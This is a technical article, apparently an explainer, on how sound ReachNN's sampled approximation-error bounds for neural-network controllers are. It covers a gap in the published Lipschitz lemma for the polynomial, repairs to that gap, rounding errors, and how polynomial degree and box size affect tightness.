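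|P(x) − κ(x)| = |E[κ(X) − κ(x)]| ≤ E|κ(X) − κ(x)| ≤ L · E‖X − x‖ ≤ L · √(E‖X − x‖²).

The first inequality holds because the size of an average is at most the average size. The second applies the Lipschitz condition at each grid point. The third holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

What remains is the average squared distance between X and x. In input j, the fraction of heads k_j/d_j has mean t_j and variance t_j(1 − t_j)/d_j, and the box stretches it by the width w_j. Adding up the inputs gives

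E‖X − x‖² = Σ w_j² · t_j(1 − t_j)/d_j.

The product t_j(1 − t_j) is at most 1/4, which it reaches in the middle of the interval. Therefore, at every point of the box,

|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ (L/2) · √(Σ w_j²/d_j).

*Multivariate Bernstein Polynomials* contains this proof for the unit cube, where every width is 1, and Güntürk and Li (2023), in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks*, give a short version for equal degrees. Huang and colleagues transfer the result to a general box by rescaling the box to the unit cube and multiplying L by the largest width. Their bound is

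ε = (L/2) · √(Σ 1/d_j) · max w_j.

This is also correct, but it treats every side of the box as having the length of the longest side. On a box with widths 1 and 0.1 and degree (10, 1), it gives 0.52L, while the form with each width inside the sum gives 0.17L. The two forms agree when all sides have the same length.

For the one-neuron controller with degree (1, 1) and L = √2, both forms give

ε = (√2/2) · √(1 + 1) · 1 = 1.0,

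against a true largest error of 0.25. A bound of 1.0 is useless here. The controller and the polynomial both stay between 0 and 1 on the unit square, so they could never differ by more than 1 anyway.

The bound is loose partly because of the Lipschitz step. At the point (0.5, 0.5), X is one of the four corners with equal probability, and each corner is 0.707 away. The Lipschitz condition allows the controller's value to differ by up to √2 · 0.707 = 1 at each corner. The value is 0 at the point and 0, 0, 0 and 1 at the corners, so the average change is 0.25. The bound also does not account for cancellation. For an affine controller, the changes at grid points on opposite sides of x cancel and the true error is zero, but the a priori bound is positive unless the controller is constant.

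In sigmoid and tanh networks, the controller's slopes are themselves Lipschitz, so the linear part of the change averages out exactly and only the curvature contributes to the error. Güntürk and Li prove a bound based on this. With degree n in each of m inputs, it is m/(8n) times a constant that limits the function's slopes and how fast they change. The bound requires limits on the network's curvature as well as its slope, and ReachNN does not use it.

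### The sampled bound

Huang and colleagues regard the a priori bound as advance information about precision and describe it as often over-conservative. The ε that ReachNN passes to Flow* comes from sampling. ReachNN cuts the box into p_1 × … × p_m equal cells, where p_j is the number of cells along input j. At the centre c of each cell, it evaluates both the network and the polynomial and records the gap |P(c) − κ(c)|. The sampled bound is

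ε = (largest gap at any centre) + δ, where δ = L · √(Σ (w_j/p_j)²).

The grid term δ is L times the diagonal of one cell. It covers whatever the error might do between the centres.

To see why this is enough, take any point x and let c be the centre of its cell. The error at x splits into three parts:

|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ |P(x) − P(c)| + |P(c) − κ(c)| + |κ(c) − κ(x)|.

The middle part is the gap that ReachNN measured. The last part is the change in the network between c and x, which is at most L times half the diagonal because x is at most half a diagonal from c. The first part is the same change for the polynomial, and it has the same bound if L is also a Lipschitz constant for P. Huang and colleagues take this condition from an earlier result on Bernstein polynomials, but that step needs closer examination. The two half diagonals add up to one full diagonal, which gives δ.

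The sampled bound converges to the true largest error ε* as the grid becomes finer. Each centre is a point in the box, so the largest gap at the centres is at most ε*. The sampled bound therefore lies between ε* and ε* + δ, and δ shrinks towards zero as the numbers of cells grow. The a priori bound need not converge to ε*, because with the box and the polynomial fixed, further analysis of the network can lower it only by lowering L.

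For the one-neuron controller with degree (1, 1), a 10 by 10 grid has cells 0.1 wide, and δ = √2 · √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.2. The centres lie at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 in each input. The largest gap is at (0.45, 0.55), where the controller is 0 and the polynomial x1·x2 is 0.2475. The bound is 0.4475. Finer grids give:

| Method | Comparisons with the network | Largest gap found | Grid term δ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
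| A priori | 0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 0.2475 | 0.2 | 0.4475 |
| 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 0.249975 | 0.02 | about 0.270 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 grid | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.002 | about 0.252 |

A hundred comparisons find the largest gap to within 1%, so the other 9,900 in the second grid serve almost entirely to reduce the grid term. On a very coarse grid, the sampled bound is worse than the a priori bound. With 2 × 2 cells, δ alone is 1.0 and the sampled bound is 1.19.

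The grid term can dominate in real controllers too. For the first benchmark's ReLU controller, Huang and colleagues used degree (1, 1), allowed a grid term of at most 0.001, and reported an error bound of 0.0009995. Nearly all of that bound comes from the method's allowance for unseen points, and almost none from differences between the polynomial and the network at the centres, as one would expect if each box lay inside a single affine region of the network.

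### Choosing the grid

In practice the user sets a target for δ, and ReachNN computes the number of cells along each input as

p_j = ⌈L · w_j · √m / δ⌉,

where m is the number of inputs and the brackets mean rounding up. With this choice each cell has width at most δ/(L·√m) in every input. The sum of the m squared widths is then at most δ²/L², and L times the diagonal is at most δ. For the one-neuron controller, a target of 0.2 gives √2 · 1 · √2 / 0.2 = 10 cells per input, and a target of 0.02 gives 100. Rounding up usually makes the actual grid term a little smaller than the target, which explains how the benchmark's bound could come out just under 0.001.

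Huang and colleagues call this adaptive sampling. The grid depends on L and the widths of the box, both of which change from one control step to the next, and a controller with a smaller L gets a coarser grid. If L = 2, the target is 0.01, and the box is 0.1 by 0.02, the rule gives 29 cells along the first input and 6 along the second. That makes 174 cells in total, compared with 841 for a grid with 29 in both directions.

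ReachNN fixes a grid of equal-sized cells before the first comparison and does not adapt it to the errors it finds, even though the error is usually much larger in some parts of the box than in others. With the 10 by 10 grid, 52 of the 100 cells of the one-neuron controller have gaps below 0.07, so their bounds are already below 0.27. Cutting only the other 48 cells into 100 smaller ones each would reach the same bound of 0.270 with 4,900 comparisons instead of 10,000, and refining in smaller steps would save more.

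A uniform grid lets ReachNN compute the gaps in parallel, because every cell needs the same calculation and none depends on another's result. Fan and colleagues kept the uniform grid in ReachNN* and moved this calculation to a graphics processor.

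## Are the sampled error bounds sound?

An error bound is sound if the error never exceeds it anywhere in the input box. With one input, ReachNN's sampled bound is sound as long as L is valid and the arithmetic is exact. With two or more inputs, the published proof has a gap because it assumes that the polynomial is never steeper than L allows, which is not always true. A somewhat larger grid term fixes the proof, and most published results probably hold without this change. Rounding errors are a separate problem that neither ReachNN paper discusses.

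### Random samples and a full grid

Random sampling, which the word "sampled" suggests, would give only a statistical bound. Suppose someone compares P with the network at 1,000 random inputs from the box and finds no error above ε. If errors above ε occupied 0.3% of the box or more, the chance of missing them every time would be less than 5%. So one can say with 95% confidence that errors exceed ε on less than 0.3% of the box, but the containment condition allows no such errors anywhere in the box.

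The remaining 0.3% matters because a plant's states aren't random samples. Feedback can steer every trajectory through the same small region, and the polynomial's error may be largest there. Random inputs can also miss the largest error even for a very simple function. For the one-neuron controller with degree (1, 1), the error exceeds 0.24 on only about 0.5% of the unit square, so 100 random inputs all miss that part 58% of the time.

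Some researchers deliberately choose a statistical guarantee. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues assume that the process generating a network's inputs can be modeled statistically, and they define robustness in terms of probabilities under that model. Such a guarantee suits a classifier whose inputs come from a stable source, but not the induction behind ReachNN.

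ReachNN's sampled bound is deterministic. If its premises hold, it holds for all inputs, because the grid covers the whole box and the Lipschitz constant accounts for the inputs between the cell centres.

### What the guarantee depends on

The argument has five premises:

1. L is a true upper bound on the controller's steepness over the whole box.
2. The cells cover the box, and the program evaluates the centre of every cell.
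3. The polynomial's steepness also has a valid upper bound.
4. The arithmetic is exact, or the bound includes an allowance for rounding.
5. The box contains the whole flowpipe at the start of the control step, including its interval part.

If the box misses part of the flowpipe, P can be far from the controller's output at a state the system actually reaches. The second premise rules out saving time by evaluating only some of the cells. A program that evaluates a random tenth of them has only a statistical estimate of the error, however small the cells are.

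The first premise is easy to break by accident, because it is tempting to estimate L from the same samples. Consider a controller with one input between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons:

κ(x) = 100·max(0, x − 0.295) − 200·max(0, x − 0.3) + 100·max(0, x − 0.305).

A network on [0, 1] can output zero except between 0.295 and 0.305, where its output rises to 0.5 and falls back. Its degree-1 Bernstein polynomial P uses only the values at 0 and 1, so P = 0. A grid of 50 cells has centres at 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.29, 0.31, …, 0.99, which all miss the spike, so every measured gap between the network and P is 0. The steepest slope between neighbouring samples is also 0, so a Lipschitz constant L estimated from these samples makes the grid term 0 and the error bound 0, although the true largest error is 0.5.

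With the true constant, L = 100, the same grid gives δ = 2 and a bound of 2, which is correct but too loose to be useful. A grid of 1,000 cells lowers δ to 0.1. One of its centres, at 0.2995, lies on the spike and has a gap of 0.45, so the bound is 0.55. The layer-by-layer algorithm would return L = 424, giving looser but still sound bounds.

Trained controllers seldom have spikes this narrow, so a sampled L would often be large enough, but the samples can't show when it is too small.

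### The polynomial's own Lipschitz constant

The proof of the sampled bound needs a limit on |P(x) − P(c)|, the change in the polynomial between an input x and the centre c of its cell. Huang and colleagues bound this change by L times the distance between x and c in their Lemma 3.10, citing Brown, Elliott and Paget (1987), *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function*.

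That theorem concerns functions of one variable. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has Lipschitz constant A, then so do all its Bernstein polynomials. Tachev (2013), in *Global smoothness preservation with second order modulus of smoothness*, traces it to a 1965 note by Hajek. Lindvall, and then Brown, Elliott and Paget, extended it to the weaker condition |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ A·|x − y|^α, with α between 0 and 1.

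The reason behind the theorem is short. Differentiating the Bernstein polynomial of degree d gives

P'(x) = Σ d·[f((k+1)/d) − f(k/d)] · C(d−1, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(d−1−k), summed over k = 0, …, d − 1.

Each bracket times d is the slope of f between two neighbouring grid points, which lies between −L and L. The weights are the binomial probabilities for d − 1 coin flips, so P'(x) is a weighted average of these slopes and also lies between −L and L.

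*On partial derivatives of multivariate Bernstein polynomials* (Veretennikov and Veretennikova, 2015) proves the corresponding formula for several inputs. The slope of P along input j is an average of the controller's slopes between grid points that are neighbours along input j. On a box, each of these slopes is the difference between the controller's values at two neighbouring grid points, divided by their spacing w_j/d_j. So along each input separately, P is never steeper than L.

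With more than one input, the Bernstein polynomial P can be steeper than the controller it approximates. P's maximum slope at a point is the square root of the sum of its squared slopes along the m inputs, so it is √m·L if all those slopes equal L. A differentiable controller with Lipschitz constant L can't have slope L along two inputs at the same point, because its maximum slope there would be at least √2·L. P can, because its slopes along x1 and x2 come from different pairs of grid points.

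The distance from the origin, κ(x1, x2) = √(x1² + x2²), shows this on the unit square. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Its corner values are 0, 1, 1 and √2, so for degree (1, 1)

P = x1 + x2 − (2 − √2)·x1·x2.

Near the origin, the last term is negligible and P is almost x1 + x2. Raising both inputs from 0 to 0.01 moves the point a distance of 0.0141 and raises P by 0.0199. The steepness of P at the origin is √2. A higher degree doesn't reduce it, because the value at the first grid point along either axis always equals that point's distance from the origin, so both slopes at the origin remain 1.

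The factor √m is also the worst case for m inputs. Yadav and Mauroy (2024) state in *Approximation of the Koopman operator via Bernstein polynomials* that a function's Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the sum of its squared Lipschitz constants along each input. For P, each of those constants is at most L, so its overall Lipschitz constant is at most √m L.

Mathematicians had studied the several-variable question well before 2019, and the answer depends on how distance is measured. If the distance between two inputs is the sum of the differences in their coordinates, the Lipschitz constant carries over unchanged, because only the largest slope along a single input matters. *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* (Başcanbaz-Tunca, Erençin and İnce-İlarslan, 2016) proves this for a family that includes the Bernstein polynomials on a triangle. With Euclidean distance, *The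 best Lipschitz constants of Bernstein polynomials and Bezier nets* (Falai, 1995) shows that the constant on a triangle can grow by a factor of 1/cos φ, where φ is half the largest angle. If the largest angle is a right angle, the factor is √2, the same as on the square.

If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the factor is m. For example, max(x1, x2) has Lipschitz constant 1 under this distance, but its polynomial of degree (1, 1), x1 + x2 − x1·x2, rises by almost 0.02 when both inputs rise from 0 to 0.01. *Best constants for tensor products of Bernstein, Szász and Baskakov operators* (de la Cal and Valle, 2000) gives a related result for the modulus of continuity, which is the largest change in a function over a given distance. For this distance and equal degrees in all inputs, the best constant for the modulus equals the number of inputs when there are three or more.

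### A cell where the lemma fails

A polynomial steeper than L doesn't by itself disprove the lemma, because the lemma adds two worst cases that might never occur together. They occur together in the following example.

Take the unit square, degree (1, 1), L = 1, and a controller with value 0 at the corner (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners. Then

P = x1 + x2 − x1·x2.

A 50 by 50 grid has cells 0.02 wide. One cell has its centre at c = (0.11, 0.11) and its upper right corner at q = (0.12, 0.12). Let κ(c) = 0.15 and κ(q) = 0.136.

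These six values are compatible with L = 1 if no two of them differ by more than the distance between their points:

| Points | Difference in value | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| c and q | 0.014 | 0.0141 |
| (0, 0) and c | 0.150 | 0.1556 |
| (0, 0) and q | 0.136 | 0.1697 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), and c | 0.850 | 0.8968 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), and q | 0.864 | 0.8881 |
| (1, 1) and c | 0.850 | 1.2587 |
| (1, 1) and q | 0.864 | 1.2445 |

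The values at two corners of the square differ by at most 1, and the corners are at least 1 apart. So a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that takes all six values exists. One such function is

κ(x) = the smallest of v_i + ‖x − p_i‖ over the six points p_i with values v_i.

Each of the six terms changes by at most the distance moved, so their minimum does too. At each p_i the minimum is v_i, because no other term is smaller there (see the table).

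The polynomial and the controller then compare as follows:

- At the centre, P(c) = 0.22 − 0.0121 = 0.2079, and the measured gap is 0.2079 − 0.15 = 0.0579.
- The grid term is δ = √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.0283.
- The lemma therefore limits the error anywhere in this cell to 0.0579 + 0.0283 = 0.0862.
- At the cell's corner, P(q) = 0.24 − 0.0144 = 0.2256, and the error is 0.2256 − 0.136 = 0.0896.

The error at q exceeds the lemma's bound. The polynomial rises by 0.0177 between c and q, while the lemma assumes a rise of at most 0.0141. κ isn't a ReLU network, but a large enough ReLU network can approximate its values and Lipschitz constant as closely as desired, so the lemma fails for networks too.

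The ε that ReachNN would use is still large enough for this controller, because it combines the grid term with the largest gap anywhere in the box. Since κ(q) = 0.136 and L = 1, the controller's value at the centre (0.31, 0.31) is at most 0.136 + 0.269 = 0.405. The polynomial's value there is 0.524, so the gap is at least 0.119 and ε is at least 0.147. The example shows that the step the proof relies on is false, but it doesn't show whether the final theorem can fail.

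The lemma's wording has a second flaw, which appears even with one input. It requires only that L be a Lipschitz constant of κ on the single cell, but the slope of P depends on the controller's values across the whole box. For example, if κ(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) on the interval from 0 to 1, degree 1 gives P = x/2. The controller is constant on the cell from 0.1 to 0.2, so L = 0 is valid there. The lemma then bounds the error across the cell by the error at its centre, 0.075, but the error at 0.2 is 0.1. Huang and colleagues' final theorem avoids this problem by using one L for the whole box, but the problem returns if the bound is tightened with a separate L for each cell.

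### Two repairs

The simplest repair uses the worst case, √m·L, for the polynomial. Let r be half the diagonal of a cell, so that δ = 2·L·r. Between the centre and any point of the cell, the controller changes by at most L·r and the polynomial by at most √m·L·r. The sum is

(1 + √m)·L·r = δ·(1 + √m)/2.

So multiplying the grid term by (1 + √m)/2 makes the bound sound. In the example this gives 0.0579 + 0.0341 = 0.0920, which covers the error of 0.0896. To keep the grid term at the same target, ReachNN would need (1 + √m)/2 times as many cells along every input:

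| Inputs | Steepest possible polynomial | Factor on the grid term | Increase in the number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.41·L | 1.21 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 1.73·L | 1.37 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2·L | 1.5 | 5.1 times |

The other repair bounds the slopes of P from the grid values used to build it. For each input j, take the largest difference between two neighbouring grid values along that input and divide it by their spacing:

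S_j = (d_j/w_j) · max |κ(next grid point) − κ(this grid point)|.

By the derivative formula, the slope of P along input j is never more than S_j. A point in a cell is at most w_j/(2·p_j) away from the centre along input j, so the corrected grid term is

Σ S_j·w_j/(2·p_j) + L·r.

The second repair needs no new network evaluations, and since no S_j exceeds L, it never gives a larger result than the first. In the counterexample, the slopes S_1 and S_2 are both 1, and the two repairs give the same result.

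The second repair can even give a smaller bound than the original, because the values S_j come from the network's real outputs, whereas L usually comes from a loose product of norms. Suppose the controller is x1 on the box, but the layer-by-layer algorithm returns L = 3. ReachNN's grid term is then 6·r. The polynomial's slopes are S_1 = 1 and S_2 = 0, so the polynomial's part is at most r and the corrected grid term is at most 4·r.

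For the one-neuron controller with degree (1, 1), the partial derivatives of P = x1·x2 are x2 and x1, so the gradient norm of P is at most √2, which equals L. The gap in the proof therefore doesn't affect the bounds calculated earlier for that controller. It also doesn't affect the a priori bound for any controller, because that bound's proof uses only the Lipschitz constant of κ.

### How often the gap could matter

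The shortfall is very small whenever the largest error occurs inside the box rather than on its boundary. Let x* be the point with the largest error, and suppose that P(x*) > κ(x*). A small step h in any direction can't increase the error, so

P(x* + h) − κ(x* + h) ≤ P(x*) − κ(x*).

Rearranging gives

P(x* + h) − P(x*) ≤ κ(x* + h) − κ(x*) ≤ L·‖h‖.

If h points in the direction in which P rises fastest, this inequality implies that the slope of P at x* is at most L. When κ(x*) is larger than P(x*), the same argument works with the direction in which P falls fastest. So the slope bound that Huang and colleagues assumed everywhere holds at the point where the error is largest.

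Away from x* the slope of P can change. Let K be the largest rate at which it does so. Between x* and the centre of its cell, P then changes by at most L·r + K·r²/2, and the true largest error is at most

(largest gap at any centre) + δ + K·r²/2.

For the polynomial x1 + x2 − x1·x2, K = 1. On the 50 by 50 grid, r = 0.0141, so the sampled bound can be too small by at most 0.0001, while the grid term is 0.028. Halving the cell width halves δ and divides the shortfall by four.

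This argument does not cover the boundary of the box. If x* lies on the boundary, the comparison holds only for steps that stay in the box, and P may be steepest in a direction that leaves it. P could then change at a rate greater than L between x* and the nearest centres. The error is zero at the corners of the box, but the argument does not limit the shortfall along the rest of the boundary.

In practice, an overestimated L provides another margin. If the L that ReachNN computes is at least (1 + √m)/2 times the controller's true constant on the box, the unrepaired grid term covers the steeper polynomial. This requires an overestimate of 21% for two inputs, 37% for three and 50% for four. Splittgerber's comparison of the plain product of norms with exact constants found ratios between 1.3 and 3.4 on small trained networks. The published ReachNN runs had two to four inputs, so they probably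 had enough margin. Replacing the layer-by-layer algorithm with an exact method would remove this margin and, unless the grid term is also repaired, could make a sound bound unsound.

Even without that slack, correcting the published error bounds would increase them only moderately. For the first benchmark's ReLU controller, the bound would grow from 0.0009995 to at most about 0.0012. Huang and colleagues used a larger bound of 0.0077 to prove that the same plant reaches its goal with a sigmoid controller, so an increase of 0.0002 is unlikely to matter. The fifth benchmark's ReLU controller has three inputs and a bound of 0.0040, nearly all of which is the grid term. The correction could raise the bound to 0.0054, and Flow* would have to be rerun to check whether the proof still holds.

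### Rounding errors

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits and single-precision numbers about 7. Neither Huang and colleagues (2019) nor Fan and colleagues (2020) mention rounding, although Fan and colleagues describe the error bounds of ReachNN* as provable. Their usage guide for the code doesn't mention it either.

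Rounding enters the method at several points, with different consequences. Small errors in the grid values do little harm because, as Yadav and Mauroy note, the averaging in a Bernstein polynomial never amplifies errors in the function's values. If each grid value is off by at most 10⁻⁶, P is off by at most 10⁻⁶. These errors don't threaten the proof as long as the program measures the gaps with the polynomial it actually sends to Flow* and the slope bound holds for that polynomial. The same is true of rounding errors from converting P from its Bernstein form into ordinary powers. If the program measures the gaps before the conversion, they won't include any change the conversion makes to P.

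Flow* guards against rounding error by computing with intervals and rounding their ends outwards. It does this with the MPFR library, which the ReachNN* installation instructions list as a dependency. But ReachNN* runs its approximation error analysis outside Flow*, in Python and the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Flow* receives ε as a finished number, so its outward rounding can't correct an ε that is too small.

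Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with ε. Huang and colleagues report error bounds from about 0.001 to 0.023, while evaluating a small network with weights of ordinary size in single precision typically causes errors of around a millionth. The 2019 prototype seems to have used double precision for at least some calculations, since Huang and colleagues measured differences of about 10⁻¹² between a ReLU network and its polynomial, which are too small for single precision to resolve. The grid term also tends to be larger than needed, which leaves room for small rounding errors, though nobody has proved that this is always the case.

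An extreme network shows how the bound can fail. Consider one ReLU neuron with a large bias, followed by an output layer that subtracts the bias again:

κ(x) = max(0, x + 33,554,432) − 33,554,432, for x between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic, κ(x) = x. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 33,554,432 are 4 apart, so x + 33,554,432 rounds to 33,554,432 and the network returns 0 for every x. ReachNN would build P = 0 and measure a gap of 0 at every cell centre. All the weights are 1, so L = 1, and with 100 cells the bound would be 0.01. If the real controller runs in double precision, its output at x = 1 is 1, so the true error there is 1, which is 100 times the bound.

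Training rarely produces a bias like this, but the problem does affect established verifiers. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found inputs that violate robustness guarantees issued by a verifier that is exact in theory. Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), designed networks with hidden behaviour that such a verifier misses because of rounding. Both results concern classifiers and verifiers built on optimisation solvers, so they don't show that ReachNN has returned a wrong answer. They do show that a program based on a correct theorem can still give wrong answers if it ignores rounding, especially if someone designs the network to exploit it.

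The Lipschitz constant L can also be too small. Some common programs estimate the norm of a weight matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, which approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is a safe replacement because it is never less than the true norm and is easy to round upwards. For a layer with 20 inputs and 20 neurons, it can be larger than the true norm by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5.

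To account for rounding in the comparisons at the centres, a program can evaluate the network and the polynomial in interval arithmetic with outward rounding and use the largest possible gap, which makes each comparison modestly slower. Alternatively, one can prove once that rounding changes any computed gap by at most a small number ρ, and add ρ to ε. The deployed controller also rounds, possibly on different hardware and in lower precision than the verifier, so its output differs slightly from the mathematical function κ. If that difference is at most ρ′, adding ρ′ to ε as well extends the proof from κ to the deployed controller.

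## How do polynomial degree and box size affect tightness?

The sampled bound is the largest gap at the cell centres plus the grid term δ. On a reasonably fine grid, the largest gap is close to the real error, meaning the largest error anywhere on the box. The two parts respond to different choices:

| Change | Real error | Grid term | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer grid | No change | Falls with the cell width | More network evaluations |
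| Higher degree | Falls, unless it is already zero | No change | More polynomial terms in Flow* |
| Smaller box | Falls, unless it is already zero | Falls, for the same number of cells | More flowpipe computations |

### How fast the real error falls

If the controller is affine on the box, the actual approximation error is zero at every degree and box size. Otherwise, how fast the error shrinks as the degree rises or the box gets smaller depends on whether the controller curves smoothly or has a kink.

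Take a smooth controller with one input, and let M be a bound on the size of its second derivative on the box. As in the proof of the a priori bound, fix a point x and let X be the random grid point that the coin tosses pick out. The value κ(X) differs from the tangent line at x by at most M·(X − x)²/2. The tangent line itself averages to κ(x), because the average of X is x. Only the curved part is left:

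|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ (M/2) · E(X − x)² = (M/2) · w² · t(1 − t)/d ≤ M·w²/(8d).

With several inputs, one can apply the formula to one input at a time. Averaging along the second input alone leaves an error of at most M_2·w_2²/(8d_2). Averaging along the first input cannot enlarge that error, and adds at most M_1·w_1²/(8d_1) of its own. For m inputs this gives

real error ≤ Σ M_j·w_j²/(8d_j),

where M_j bounds the second derivative along input j. Halving every side of the box therefore quarters the bound, and doubling every degree halves it. Mixed derivatives do not appear. The product x1·x2, for example, is curved, but it has no curvature along either input alone, and degree (1, 1) reproduces it exactly.

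For κ(x) = x² the bound is exact. Here M = 2, so the bound is w²/(4d), and the true error, w²·t(1 − t)/d, reaches that value at the midpoint of the interval. Yadav and Mauroy provide a numerical check with two inputs. They approximated the motion of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, and measured one-step prediction errors of 0.0290, 0.0144 and 0.0115 at degrees 10, 20 and 25. Each error multiplied by its degree is about 0.29, which is consistent with the bound's 1/d scaling.

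A ReLU kink follows a slower law. Let the controller be max(0, z) with z = a_1·x_1 + … + a_m·x_m + b. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and P reproduces the affine half exactly, all of the error comes from |z|/2. At a point on the kink, where z = 0, the error is half the average size of z at the random grid point. That average is at most the standard deviation of z, so

real error ≤ ¼ · √(Σ a_j²·w_j²/d_j),

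and the same limit holds at points off the kink. Halving the box now only halves the error, and halving it through the degree takes four times the degree.

For the one-neuron controller with degree d in both inputs, the error can be worked out exactly. At (0.5, 0.5) the two sets of coins act as 2d fair coins, and the error is half the probability of getting exactly d heads. Mathe (1999), in *Approximation of Holder Continuous Functions by Bernstein Polynomials*, traces formulas of this kind back to De Moivre in 1730. For large d the error approaches 0.282/√d, and the agreement is already close at low degree:

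| Degree in each input | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| 0.282/√d | 0.282 | 0.199 | 0.141 | 0.071 |

Both laws follow from an inequality in Adell and Cárdenas-Morales (2024), *Strong Converse Inequalities for Bernstein Polynomials with Explicit Asymptotic Constants*. It bounds the Bernstein error above and below by fixed multiples of the largest second difference κ(x + h) − 2κ(x) + κ(x − h), where h is at most one standard deviation of the random grid point. Over a distance h, the second difference is about M·h² for a smooth function and proportional to h at a kink. Since the largest h scales as w/√d, the error scales as w²/d for a smooth function and w/√d at a kink. The upper multiple is at most 2.5, and the lower one is at least 1/75 for high degrees. Both are loose for the functions here, since the error is about 0.5 times the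 second difference for a smooth function and 0.4 times it for |x − ½|.

This also explains why a sigmoid or tanh network gains little from its smoothness on a large box. For example, the second derivative of κ(x) = tanh(10x) reaches 77. On an interval of width 1, the smooth law gives an error bound of 9.6/d, which is too loose to be useful at low degree because the output stays between −1 and 1. At width 0.1, the bound is 0.096/d, or 0.032 at degree 3. The law's quadratic dependence on width helps only when the box is small compared with the stretch of input over which the network bends.

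### Why extra smoothness does not help

A network of tanh units has derivatives of every order, but Bernstein polynomials benefit only from the first two. Butzer's *Linear Combinations of Bernstein Polynomials* starts from a limit found by Voronovskaya: on the unit interval, d times the error at x tends to x(1 − x)/2 times the second derivative there as the degree d grows. Unless the second derivative is zero throughout, the error therefore falls like 1/d and no faster, even if the function has more derivatives. This happens because P(x) is a weighted average of the function's values at grid points. On a box of width w, the points that contribute most are spread over a distance of about w/√d, and averaging a curved function over that spread shifts its value by an amount that depends on the curvature.

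Interpolation avoids the shift because the polynomial passes through the function's values instead of averaging them. Equally spaced points are unreliable for this, so the usual choice is Chebyshev points, which are denser near the ends of the interval. According to the lecture notes *Chebyshev approximation*, the more derivatives a function has, the faster the interpolation error falls as the degree rises. For functions that extend smoothly into the complex plane around the interval, as tanh does, the error falls by a constant factor with each extra degree. For tanh(10x) on an interval of width 0.1, the standard error bound is 0.0013 for a cubic through four Chebyshev points, compared with 0.032 for the Bernstein polynomial of degree 3. Halving the interval divides the interpolation bound by 16 and the Bernstein bound by 4.

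At a kink the advantage is smaller but still large at high degree. Consider |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, with polynomials of degree 100:

| Polynomial | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Bernstein | 0.080 |
| Interpolation at Chebyshev points | at most 0.026 |
| Best possible | 0.0028 |

The last row relies on Bernstein's 1914 proof that the best error for |x|, multiplied by the degree, tends to a constant of about 0.28. Varga and Carpenter (1987) revisited this result in *On a conjecture of S. Bernstein in approximation theory*. As a check, *Barycentric-Remez for Best Approximation* reports an error of 0.0028 for the best polynomial of degree 100 for e^|x|, which has the same kink at zero. A Bernstein polynomial would need a degree of about 81,000 to match that error.

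Xie and Alanwar prove that a Taylor expansion of any degree cannot certify a set wider than a fixed cap, because the series only converges within a certain distance of its centre. For tanh(10x) expanded at zero, that distance is 0.157. Chebyshev approximations have no such cap, and the width they can certify grows linearly with the degree. Bernstein polynomials have no cap either, since they converge on any box, but they converge slowly.

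Bernstein polynomials can converge faster without any new evaluations of the network. Güntürk and Li use an iterated version, which in its simplest form builds P and then adds the Bernstein polynomial of the remaining error κ − P, using only values already available on the grid. For x² on the unit interval, this reduces the error from 1/(4d) to 1/(4d²), or from 0.083 to 0.028 at degree 3. With more rounds, the method makes use of higher derivatives. At a kink, it lowers the error but the rate stays at 1/√d.

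There is a reasonable case for ReachNN using none of these alternatives. The Bernstein polynomial never leaves the range of the grid values, and its slope along each input never exceeds L. These guarantees are useful at degrees of three or less. Interpolation and the iterated version lose the first guarantee and can lose the second, so the grid term would need a separate slope bound. A better polynomial also reduces only the real error, which was not the part that mattered in many of the published runs.

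### What the a priori bound would require

The a priori bound always follows the slow law, w/√d, because it uses only L. Take two inputs, L = 10, a box 0.1 wide on both sides, and degree (3, 3). The bound is

(10/2) · √(1/3 + 1/3) · 0.1 = 0.408.

Lowering the error bound to 0.01 by raising the degree alone requires degree 5,000 in each of the two inputs, which gives a polynomial with about 25 million coefficients. Cutting each side of the box into 41 parts reaches the same bound without raising the degree, but makes 1,681 boxes.

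For one input, the bound is L·w/(2√d). Mathe shows that for a function shaped like |x − ½|, the true error approaches L·w/√(2πd), which is 80% of the bound. Any bound based only on L must also hold for that function, so a better proof would not tighten it much. A substantially tighter bound requires more information about the controller, such as its curvature or its values at many points.

### What splitting the box changes

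Splitting a box does not change the number of comparisons the sampled bound needs at equal L and δ, apart from rounding. With the same L = 10 and a target of 0.01 for δ, the box above needs 142 cells along each side, or 20,164 in total. If it is cut into four, each quarter needs 71 cells along each side, or 5,041, and the total is again 20,164. The split reduces the real error to a quarter for a smooth controller and to about half at a kink.

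Splitting the box reduces the number of comparisons only if L is smaller on some of the pieces. When the unit square is cut into four, the one-neuron controller is zero on the lower left quarter, so the layer-by-layer algorithm returns L = 0 and that quarter needs almost no samples. On the upper right quarter, the controller is affine and the actual error is zero, but L is still √2, so the grid stays as fine as before. The other two quarters each contain a half-size copy of the original kink, so the largest error at degree (1, 1) falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

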